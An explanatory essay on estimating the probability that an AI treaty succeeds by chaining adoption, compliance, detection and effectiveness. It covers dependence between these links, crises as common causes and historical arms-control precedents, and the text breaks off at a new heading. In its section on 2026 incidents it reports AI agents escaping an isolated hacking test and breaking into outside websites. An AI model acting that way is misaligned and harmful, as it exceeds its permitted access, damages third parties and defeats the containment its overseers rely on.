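# Correlated links in chained probability estimates of treaty success

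## The links in a treaty forecast and how to multiply them

An international treaty on artificial intelligence would be an agreement between states to limit how far, or how fast, anyone develops the most capable AI systems. It would reduce risk only if governments brought it into force, the states that joined kept it, other states noticed cheating, and the restrictions prevented the harm they were aimed at. Forecasters often assign a probability to each of these steps and multiply them to get a chained estimate. Engineers estimate the chance that a complicated machine fails in much the same way.

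The steps in a treaty forecast are dependent, meaning that the outcome of one changes the probability of another. For example, a government frightened enough to sign a treaty may also be frightened enough to keep it, in which case learning that it has signed should raise one's estimate that it will comply. Multiplication still works for dependent steps, but only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People who write down four plausible probabilities often don't say whether the numbers are conditional.

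### The treaty in question

"An AI treaty" is too vague to forecast, so it helps to work from a specific draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one with fifteen articles and a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

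The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions made by the technical body below the council. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow them. States that join would get access to AI chips, and those reluctant to join could face economic sanctions.

The draft mainly restricts training, the computation that produces an AI model, which is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10^23. These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

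Limits on training are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days of entry into force, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip for data centres) into declared facilities under continuous on-site verification. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that they would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster could do some training that should be monitored, but would take a long time to do training that is banned. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

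A third group of provisions restricts research, because better algorithms could produce more capable systems without more computing power. The draft covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would let developers escape the monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. To verify compliance, the coalition would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, offer asylum to whistleblowers and carry out "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which matters for any forecast because, as drafted, either Washington or Beijing could refuse to approve an inspection of its own territory. For undeclared sites, each would depend heavily on its own intelligence service to watch the other. If states found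 a violation, they could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities.

Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path, which they offer as one possibility and not as a recommendation. It starts with a joint US–Chinese declaration and some information sharing. Confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs come next, followed by negotiation and trials of the verification methods. The full agreement comes only at the fourth stage, and the last two stages concern solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

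The drafters believe that their proposal would be technically sufficient if states implemented it as of November 2025, but they say that the political will does not exist. Of the measures meant to stop cheating and to contain states outside the agreement, they write that "it's hard to predict how successful they will be". They single out two ways to fail, a country that never joined and a covert state-backed project in a country that did, but give no probability for either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly describes how one might model the leading states as rational actors with quantified beliefs about AI risk, but sets out the considerations only in words.

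Other treaties would need their own forecasts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found compute thresholds for regulation that ran from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Its own recommendation is milder than the MIRI draft. Above a threshold, developers would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. Multiplying the chance that a mild treaty is adopted by the chance that a severe one is effective does not give the chance of success for either treaty.

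### Four links and an invented example

The chain has four links. The probabilities in the right-hand column are invented and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Link | What has to be true | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption (A) | The treaty enters into force with the states whose participation it needs | 0.20 |
| Compliance (C) | The states bound by the treaty keep its restrictions | 0.60 |
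| Detection (D) | Other states find a violation, if there is one, early enough to act on it | 0.50 |
| Effectiveness (E) | The restrictions, if kept, prevent the harm they target | 0.50 |

Multiplying gives 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%.

For the MIRI draft, adoption means at least that the United States and China both join, so a treaty among forty other countries would not count. Compliance means following the chip, training and research rules together. This is demanding because a state might declare all its data centres and still let a few researchers continue forbidden work.

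Detection depends very much on what there is to detect. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 H100-class chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably also fairly easy. At 1,000 they are unsure, and below 100 they expect real difficulty. A single figure of 0.50 averages over all of these. (It also sits a little oddly in the chain, since a treaty that every state keeps has no violation to detect.)

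Effectiveness is the link that diplomats could influence least once the text was final. The drafters acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. The computation needed to reach a given capability has also been falling by a factor of about three each year. If the research restrictions failed to stop that trend, a limit that was safe when the treaty was signed might not be safe five years later, even if every state stayed under it.

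Treating each link as yes-or-no is a simplification. The 3% is the chance that every link holds, so it leaves out partial success. A treaty that states mostly kept might still gain a few years, which could be very valuable.

### The chain rule

The correct way to multiply the links is

P(A and C and D and E) = P(A) × P(C|A) × P(D|A,C) × P(E|A,C,D).

The vertical bar means "given". P(C|A) is the probability of compliance given adoption, and P(D|A,C) is the probability of detection given both adoption and compliance. These are conditional probabilities. P(C), the probability of compliance whether or not the other links hold, is an unconditional probability.

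The rule holds however the links are related. The probability of compliance given adoption is defined as P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C|A). Repeating this step for detection and then for effectiveness gives the full formula.

The order of the links doesn't affect the product as long as the conditional probabilities are consistent with one another, so a forecaster can start with whichever link is easiest to think about and condition the others on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective verification could be a catalyst for agreements, as it has been in the past, which is a reason to start with detection. A forecaster who finds that persuasive might first estimate how likely it is that good verification tools will exist, and then how likely governments are to adopt a treaty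 if those tools exist.

A common shortcut is to multiply the unconditional probabilities, P(A) × P(C) × P(D) × P(E). This gives the right answer when the links are independent, meaning that learning how some of them turned out would not change the probability of another. Then P(C|A) equals P(C), P(D|A,C) equals P(D), and P(E|A,C,D) equals P(E). Without independence, the shortcut would be right only if its errors happened to cancel.

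Links can be independent in every pair and still be dependent as a group, so checking them two at a time is not enough. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and considers three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these events are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in eight, but the true chance of all three is one in four, because two heads always match. A forecaster who has concluded that neither adoption nor detection alone changes the probability of effectiveness still has to check whether the two together change it.

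### Compliance with a treaty that does not exist

It is unclear what event the unconditional probability of compliance, P(C), describes. In the invented example, there is an 80% chance that no treaty enters into force, which would leave states with nothing to comply with or violate.

One answer is to count every case without a treaty as a case without compliance. This is coherent, but P(C) can then never exceed P(A), and multiplying the two counts the failure to adopt twice. Suppose adoption has a probability of 0.20 and states would comply with an adopted treaty 60% of the time. P(C) is then 0.12, which is already the probability of both adoption and compliance. Multiplying by 0.20 again gives 0.024, a fifth of the correct figure.

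The better reading is "would comply if bound". Compliance then describes how states are disposed to behave, and a state can have that disposition whether or not a treaty ever exists, much as a person can be someone who would repay a loan without ever having taken one out. Now P(C) has a definite meaning. It is an average over the cases with a treaty and the cases without:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A).

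With the example's numbers, 0.60 = 0.20 × P(C|A) + 0.80 × P(C|not A), and many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The probability of compliance could be 0.60 whether or not the treaty comes into force. It could also be 0.90 if the treaty comes into force and 0.525 if it does not, which would make sense if governments that would keep a treaty are also the ones that manage to conclude it. The compliance link in the chain should be P(C|A). If that is 0.90 rather than 0.60 and the other two links stay at 0.50, the product rises from 3% to 4.5%.

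The figure of 0.60 is therefore ambiguous by itself. Someone estimating whether states would comply with an AI treaty may picture today's governments with a treaty suddenly imposed on them, or the governments that would actually have negotiated and ratified it. If all four figures were estimated in the second way, each conditional on the links before it, their product of 3% is correct whether or not the links are independent. If they were estimated in the first way, the 3% assumes that the links are independent, which perhaps nobody has checked. This ambiguity is one of the points in dispute when a forecast is accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of making an outcome look improbable by listing many steps and giving each a middling probability.

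Detection and effectiveness need the same treatment. Detection means that other states would find a violation if there were one, and effectiveness means that the restrictions would prevent the harm if states kept them. With these definitions, all four links have unconditional probabilities, so we can ask how large the shortcut's error can be.

### How far dependence can move the answer

Suppose that the four unconditional probabilities are exactly right and that nothing at all is known about how the links depend on each other. The chance that all four hold still has limits. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them in the 1930s, building on work by George Boole, and the derivation takes two lines:

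- All four links can hold only when the least likely one does, so the joint probability is at most 0.20.
- The chain breaks only if at least one link fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the four chances of failure, so the joint probability is at least 1 − (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.50) = −1.2, which means that the floor is 0.

The probability of success can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20%. It would be 20% if governments adopted the treaty only when all the other links were sure to hold. It would be 0 if, for example, detection worked in exactly the half of cases where the restrictions were useless. Something like this could happen if negotiators accepted intrusive inspections only in exchange for limits too loose to matter.

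The 3% answer, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of the range. Dependence could lower it by at most three percentage points or raise it by up to seventeen. These bounds show only what is possible given the four numbers, so they don't establish that 3% is probably too low. The actual direction depends on facts about states and treaties that the bounds don't take into account.

Dependence matters less when every link is strong, so forecasters most need to know how the links relate when the probabilities are modest. If each of the four links had a probability of 0.90, multiplying them as if they were independent would give about 66%, and the same two bounds would put the answer between 60% and 90%. The product could be too low by a factor of less than 1.5, compared with almost seven in the invented treaty example.

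A little knowledge about dependence also narrows the range. If the 0.60 for compliance is conditional on adoption, the first two links have a joint probability of 0.12, so the upper bound for the whole chain drops from 20% to 12%, while the lower bound stays at zero.

For two links, a single number captures the whole of the dependence:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C) + covariance.

The covariance is the true joint probability minus the joint probability under independence. It is positive when adoption and compliance tend to occur together and negative when one tends to occur without the other. With P(A) = 0.20 and P(C) = 0.60, the joint probability under independence is 0.12.

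Suppose states mostly join because they themselves have come to fear superintelligence. They would then have their own reasons to keep the rules, so P(C|A) might be 0.80. That makes the joint probability 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and gives a positive covariance of +0.04.

The covariance could be negative if the treaty enters into force mainly when powerful states have pressured reluctant ones into joining, perhaps with the sanctions that the MIRI draft keeps in reserve. Many members would then have joined unwillingly. P(C|A) might be 0.40, which gives a joint probability of 0.08 and a covariance of −0.04.

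Both stories fit the same two starting numbers, but states are twice as likely to adopt the treaty and keep it in the first as in the second. The Fréchet limits for these two links allow a covariance anywhere from −0.12 to +0.08. There is no equally short formula for four links. The coin example shows why, since every pair there has a covariance of zero and the shortcut still fails.

### Dependence in the world and in the forecaster's beliefs

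Some links are correlated because they share a cause. In discussing how to find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that states would probably enact an agreement like theirs only amid widespread concern about AI, and that such concern would probably also produce whistleblowers. In this account, public concern, not adoption, leads people to come forward, so detection is more likely when there is a treaty to enforce. A crisis could similarly make several links more likely at once.

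The same alarm may also make detection less likely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that states with a stronger belief in large-scale AI risk will care less about sovereignty, precedent and verifiability. States less concerned about sovereignty should be more willing to adopt a treaty and admit inspectors. But if frightened governments also care less about verifiability, they might sign a text with weak verification provisions, which could leave the inspectors with less to work with. It is hard to say which effect on detection would be stronger without an actual text. Since this is an assumption and not a finding, it is best taken as a reason to doubt that alarm makes every link more likely to hold.

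Timing is another real-world cause of correlation between the links, and a single figure for adoption hides it. According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring becomes harder the longer AI capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect, and at some point it might become impossible. Chips spread to more places, and each chip becomes more powerful. "The treaty enters into force" therefore covers both an early treaty with good prospects of detection and a late one with poor prospects. If most of the 0.20 for adoption comes from late treaties, the chain should use the detection figure for late treaties. A forecaster who imagines waiting for alarm to build has to weigh the gain in political will against the greater difficulty of monitoring.

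A different kind of dependence comes from the forecaster's own beliefs. A forecaster who assumes that rival great powers cannot sustain serious security agreements will lower her estimates for adoption and compliance. She will probably lower her estimate for detection too, because she does not expect rivals to let inspectors in. If the assumption is false, all these estimates will be too low, even if no event in the world affects the links together.

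Suppose she gives the assumption a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, she puts adoption at 0.10 and compliance at 0.40. If it is false, she puts them at 0.30 and 0.80. Suppose also that the two links are independent once she knows whether the assumption is true. Her overall figures are the averages, 0.20 and 0.60, the same as in the running example. But her joint probability is the average of 0.10 × 0.40 and 0.30 × 0.80, which is 0.14, not the 0.12 she would get by multiplying the averages. Given adoption, her probability of compliance should be 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70. It rises from 0.60 because the treaty's entry into force would be evidence that she was too gloomy about great powers, not because it would make any state more law-abiding.

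Dependence from a common cause and dependence from a shared assumption look the same in the formulas, since both appear as a P(C|A) that differs from P(C). On some philosophical views of probability, all dependence is a matter of belief anyway. In practice, though, the forecaster has to handle the two differently. If one cause moves two links, she has to estimate how likely the cause is and how strongly it acts on each link, and the dependence remains even if she gets both right. If the links share an assumption, she has to find it and question it, and consulting five colleagues will not help much if all five hold it. Better information can remove this second kind of dependence. If she learned for certain that great powers can sustain such agreements, adoption and compliance would become independent for her, and she could multiply 0.30 by 0.80 to get 0.24, twice what the shortcut gave her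 at the start.

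## Crises that raise several links at once

A crisis is the obvious candidate for a common cause. Suppose an AI system shuts down a country's hospitals for a week, and investigators conclude that nobody ordered it to. People who think such an event would make a treaty much more likely to succeed are relying on four separate claims:

- Frightened governments would be more willing to sign.
- Having seen the danger, they would have their own reasons to keep the terms.
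- They would accept inspectors whom they would otherwise turn away.
- They would write stronger terms.

The claim that a crisis makes signing more likely is the most plausible. A frightened public wants its leaders to do something, and leaders can sign an agreement quickly and publicly. But a weak agreement brings them as much publicity as a strong one. Chinese leaders might also see an accident in an American laboratory as an American problem, in which case the United States would have to offer China something in return for joining.

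Compliance is harder because it has to last. Governments adopt a treaty once, but the MIRI agreement anticipates that states might have to keep it for decades. Fear in 2027 does little to predict who will govern in 2040 or what they will remember. For a crisis to raise compliance over that period, it would have to produce something lasting, such as a funded inspectorate or a domestic law that is hard to repeal.

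The claim about inspectors has some technical support. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments that allow enough access can often do without verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. However, most of the methods the paper surveys need years of research and development first. A frightened government can grant access and fund that research, but it can't complete the research in a month.

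The claim about strong terms is the most doubtful. Negotiators in a crisis are rushed and tend to write rules against the accident that just happened. A treaty that prevents a repeat of the hospital shutdown might do very little about superintelligence.

### The calculation with a crisis in it

The invented example from the previous section can show how much these claims matter if they are all true. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance of happening during the forecast period, and each link has one probability in a crisis and another without one.

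| Link | In a crisis | Without a crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Effectiveness | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The averages weight the crisis column by 0.2 and the other column by 0.8. They equal the original four figures, so a forecaster who multiplies them still gets 3%. As with the assumption about great powers, she should multiply within each column first and average afterwards. (The example again assumes that the links are independent within each column.)

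In a crisis, the probability of success is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.235. Without one, it is 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.011. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.235 + 0.8 × 0.011 = 0.056, or 5.6%, almost twice the original estimate. About 84% of the successes happen in crises, although crises happen only 20% of the time.

The chain rule gives the same result and shows more clearly where the extra probability comes from. Crises account for 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 of the 0.20 probability of adoption, so 60% of adoptions happen in crises. The probability of compliance given adoption is then 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 in the shortcut. Each further link that holds raises the probability that there was a crisis. The probability of detection given adoption and compliance is 0.62, and that of effectiveness given all three is 0.64. Multiplying 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.62 × 0.64 gives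 5.6% again.

The gain depends on how many links the crisis raises. If it raised only adoption and left the others at their averages, the estimate would be exactly 3%, because the averages already include the extra adoptions. Raising compliance as well would give 3.5%, and adding detection would give 4.4%. So evidence that crises produce treaties is not enough to show that the original product was too low, unless crises also raise at least one other link.

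A crisis could also lower one of the links. Suppose that crises come too late or produce hasty terms, so that effectiveness is only 0.2 in a crisis and 0.575 otherwise. The average is still 0.50, but the product is now 0.067 in a crisis and 0.014 without one, and the overall answer falls to 2.5%. The shortcut gives too high a number here, even though three links still rise together.

Learning that a crisis has happened is a different case, and someone using the table would then move to the crisis column, where the chance of success is 23.5%. If a forecaster's 0.20 for adoption described only ordinary politics, she has a separate problem because she left crises out of her averages.

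### Cuba, Chernobyl and Syria

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of a scare that led to arms control. In October 1962, American aircraft photographed nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly placed in Cuba. Over the next two weeks, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It entered into force on 10 October, less than a year after the crisis.

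The chance of adoption seems to have risen, though not only because of the crisis, since people had been protesting against radioactive fallout since the mid-1950s. Willingness to accept inspectors did not rise enough to secure a ban on all tests. The three governments had been negotiating such a ban since 1958, and the United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. After the crisis, Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven, and the talks stalled there. Castro also refused to let United Nations inspectors confirm that the missiles had left Cuba, so the Americans monitored their removal from the air and at sea.

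The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. This made detection easy, because each side could already detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. It also made compliance easier. The parties kept the treaty, apart from some radioactive debris that leaked from underground tests. The treaty was effective against fallout, which dropped sharply, but it didn't slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and France and China never signed.

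Chernobyl led to agreements even faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before Moscow had announced the accident. By 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross borders, and it took effect on 27 October. The other, on emergency assistance, took effect in February 1987. Experts drafted both in about four weeks, working from guidelines that the agency had issued in 1984 and 1985.

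Neither convention set rules for building or running reactors. Governments did not agree on a separate nuclear safety treaty until 1994, and it relies on states reviewing each other's reports. The 1986 conventions therefore show that the crisis had a strong effect on adoption, but they offer little evidence that a crisis leads to strong terms. They also offer little evidence about whether a crisis makes states accept inspectors, because radiation crosses borders whether or not inspectors have been let in. States can also easily avoid complying with a duty to report their own accidents. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its plant there was responsible.

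On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near the Syrian capital, Damascus. The United States threatened to strike Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to do so. On 14 September, Washington and Moscow agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use. The convention entered into force for Syria a month later.

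Assad's government admitted inspectors and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. But it did not comply with the treaty. Inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, held the government responsible for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The organisation's own investigators later attributed further attacks to Syria, and in April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights.

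The threat made adoption nearly certain and got inspectors in, but the government that joined wanted to keep some of its weapons. Most of a large arsenal still left the country in the middle of a civil war, so the accession was not a failure. But a forecaster who thinks AI crises would work like this should lower the probability of compliance in the crisis column. If it is 0.40 in a crisis and 0.65 otherwise, the average is still 0.60, but the probability of compliance given adoption drops to 0.50, and the overall estimate falls from 5.6% to 3.4%.

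In all three cases, the crisis helped get states to sign. Syria was the only case where it also got inspectors into a country that had been closed to them, and their inspections eventually revealed violations. After Cuba and Chernobyl, governments moved quickly partly because they asked less of each other. This looks more like a crisis raising the chance of adoption alone, or raising it while making the treaty less effective, than like one raising every link in the chain. Better precedents for inspections include the stronger rules the IAEA introduced after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

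### Crises that led to no treaty

These three cases are famous because agreements followed them. Starting with treaties and looking back for crises makes it seem that crises produce treaties, but it doesn't show how often they do. To estimate the probability of adoption in a crisis, a forecaster needs to also count the crises after which nothing was signed or relations got worse.

Some crises have set back arms control or failed to produce stronger treaties. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and within three weeks the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, ending a moratorium it had shared with the United States and Britain for almost three years. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers that he had signed six months earlier, and the Senate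 never voted on it. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the 1994 nuclear safety treaty. The treaty's members rejected the amendment in 2015 and adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

Other important treaties did not closely follow a crisis. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 after several years of fairly calm diplomacy. In the invented table, 60% of adoptions happen in crises, and it isn't obvious that the history of arms control supports such a high share.

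Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that they differed greatly in how much they changed American policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, one of the more consequential, broke a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, much of which had already been drafted. But agreement is much easier to reach within a single legislature than between two rival powers. The International Crisis Behavior project has catalogued several hundred international crises from 1918 onward, chosen without regard to whether a treaty followed. Most plainly did not end in arms control, though in many of them the states involved had no arms control to negotiate. How often crises between rivals lead to arms control is not well established, so the 0.60 in the table isn't based on a known rate.

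The term "warning shot" can hide the same problem. It means a visible AI incident, short of catastrophe, that changes what governments are willing to do, so warning shots affect governments by definition. To make a useful forecast, forecasters need to define the incident by something other than its political effect, such as deaths or dollar damage, and estimate the government response separately.

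### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems caused several incidents that could have served as warning shots. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

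On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Washington and Beijing had already agreed at a summit in May to hold new talks on AI safety. The July breach therefore can't explain why the talks began, but it might explain why they produced an incident channel, which is the kind of agreement that governments also made after Cuba and Chernobyl.

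Progress since then has been slow. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The Straits Times quoted an investor who asked whether the text even defines an "incident". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement.

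These events have shifted the probability of adoption slightly, and only for agreements far milder than the MIRI draft. A Brookings Institution researcher told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

States have almost nothing to comply with yet. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary, and it commits companies, so even perfect adherence would be little evidence of whether governments would keep a treaty.

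Detection has hardly changed either. An incident channel works only if a government chooses to report what has gone wrong, and neither side has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The most concrete step came from outside the talks, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that export controls can make monitoring easier, because they leave fewer governments with large stocks of chips. But Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still get while they tried to build their own. A separate Chinese supply chain would give inspectors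 more to track, so the restrictions could make detection easier or harder overall.

On effectiveness, no government has agreed with another to limit training or research, and the proposals for such limits are domestic. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes his plan, which would also let the government block unsafe models. In early December, AP found no consensus in Congress on what a law should include, although 64% of Americans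 in a September poll said AI was developing too fast. Democrats will control Congress from January, and some advocates expect a deal then.

Some of the alarm in November had little to do with AI misbehaving. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that cyberattacks caused these outages, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, which is sceptical of regulation, adds that some of the trouble came from hurried repairs to security flaws that AI tools had found. Sanders nevertheless listed the outages in a Senate speech on 2 December calling AI a national emergency, as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders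 calls AI a 'national emergency'* reported. This could matter for a treaty, because politicians who act on a mistaken alarm may write rules against the wrong danger and may find it harder to raise support next time.

A better candidate for a warning shot came at the end of the month, when Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that attackers using AI tools had knocked some government systems offline and promised to push harder for international rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI helped power cyber-attack* (2026), the source for this account, summarises a single Bloomberg report. It is too early to know whether the incident will have any effect.

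A forecaster who had counted the July breach as the crisis in her table should now put her probability of adoption in a crisis somewhat below 0.60. The reduction should be modest, because only five months have passed, and the test ban took about nine after the Cuban missile crisis. She could reasonably argue instead that nobody died and that the breach was too small to count, but then a crisis has to be something worse, and she should check whether 20% is still the right probability for it. She can't keep both her old probability of a crisis and her old probability of adoption in one by deciding after each incident that it wasn't a real crisis.

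### Objections to the crisis argument

A crisis may persuade governments to race. An event that shows that a technology is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful. The bombing of Hiroshima clearly showed both, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a committee to speed up the Soviet bomb programme. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed the next year. Similar reasoning was common in 2026. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Amodei asked for a slower pace but rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

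Crises differ in how they affect states' willingness to adopt a treaty and comply with it. If one state uses AI to attack another, the victim will want the same weapon. If a system escapes from the people who built it, a rival has less reason to want a copy, since it would probably have the same trouble controlling it. The July breach was an escape of this kind. It would therefore make sense to split the crisis column into attacks and accidents, with much lower figures for adoption and compliance after an attack. A forecaster would still have to allow for confusion between the two, because a government whose networks are under attack by foreign AI agents may suspect that someone sent them even if no one did. The incident channel could help reduce this confusion.

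Another objection is that a crisis destroys the trust on which a treaty depends. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a coordinated slowdown fails for lack of trust even before any crisis, because each side would have to give up an advantage without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. Inspectors can examine a reactor, but AI development depends on data, algorithms and talent that are spread around the world. The paper argues that governments should concentrate on restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal decisions and crisis communication between the major powers.

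Defenders of a treaty can answer that verification exists for states that don't trust each other, but this answer holds only where the checking works. Washington and Moscow trusted each other very little in 1963, and they signed a ban that each could check from outside the other's territory but could not agree on one that needed inspectors. The two restraints in the Australian article are the ones that Trump and Xi took up in the autumn. The 2026 record so far fits the view that frightened rivals will agree to things that require no trust, but it gives less reason to expect them to let inspectors count each other's chips.

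The most serious objection is that the crisis may come too late. Countries negotiated nuclear treaties after they had seen what the bomb could do, but they would have to agree on a treaty to prevent superintelligence before anyone built it. An incident bad enough to frighten two great powers into a severe agreement might involve a system that is already almost uncontrollable, or methods that have already spread. In a small example from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company pointed out that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Negotiation would also take time. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons ran for two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

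Governments can shorten the delay by preparing. The Chernobyl conventions took weeks to draft because the guidelines already existed, and Congress could act after the *Exxon Valdez* because members had been arguing over the bill for years. Scher and colleagues put trials of verification methods before the full agreement in their six-stage path, which would give governments tested methods to use if an incident frightened them into acting. But preparation only helps if the incident comes early enough, and governments can't control when it happens.

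In the invented example, if the other three links stay as they are in the table and effectiveness still averages 0.50, the crisis raises the overall answer above 3% only if effectiveness in a crisis is more than about 0.28. Someone who expects most crises to come late, or to produce terms like those of 1963 and 1986, could easily put that figure lower.

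## Whether states that ratify are the ones least inclined to cheat

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat and then broke it. Most governments join treaties more freely, and most of them keep the treaties they join. Governments seldom join treaties they expect to break, so their compliance does not show that an AI treaty would probably change what they do. Political scientists use "screening" for cases where the states that join already intended to comply, and "constraining" for cases where membership changes what a state does.

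Both lead to good compliance, but they affect a forecast differently. Screening raises the probability of compliance given adoption, which is the figure that belongs in the chain. High compliance doesn't show that the treaty reduces risk, because members might have behaved just as well without it. To judge whether it does, a forecaster needs the treaty effect, which is the difference between what states do under the treaty and what they would have done without it.

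### Easy promises

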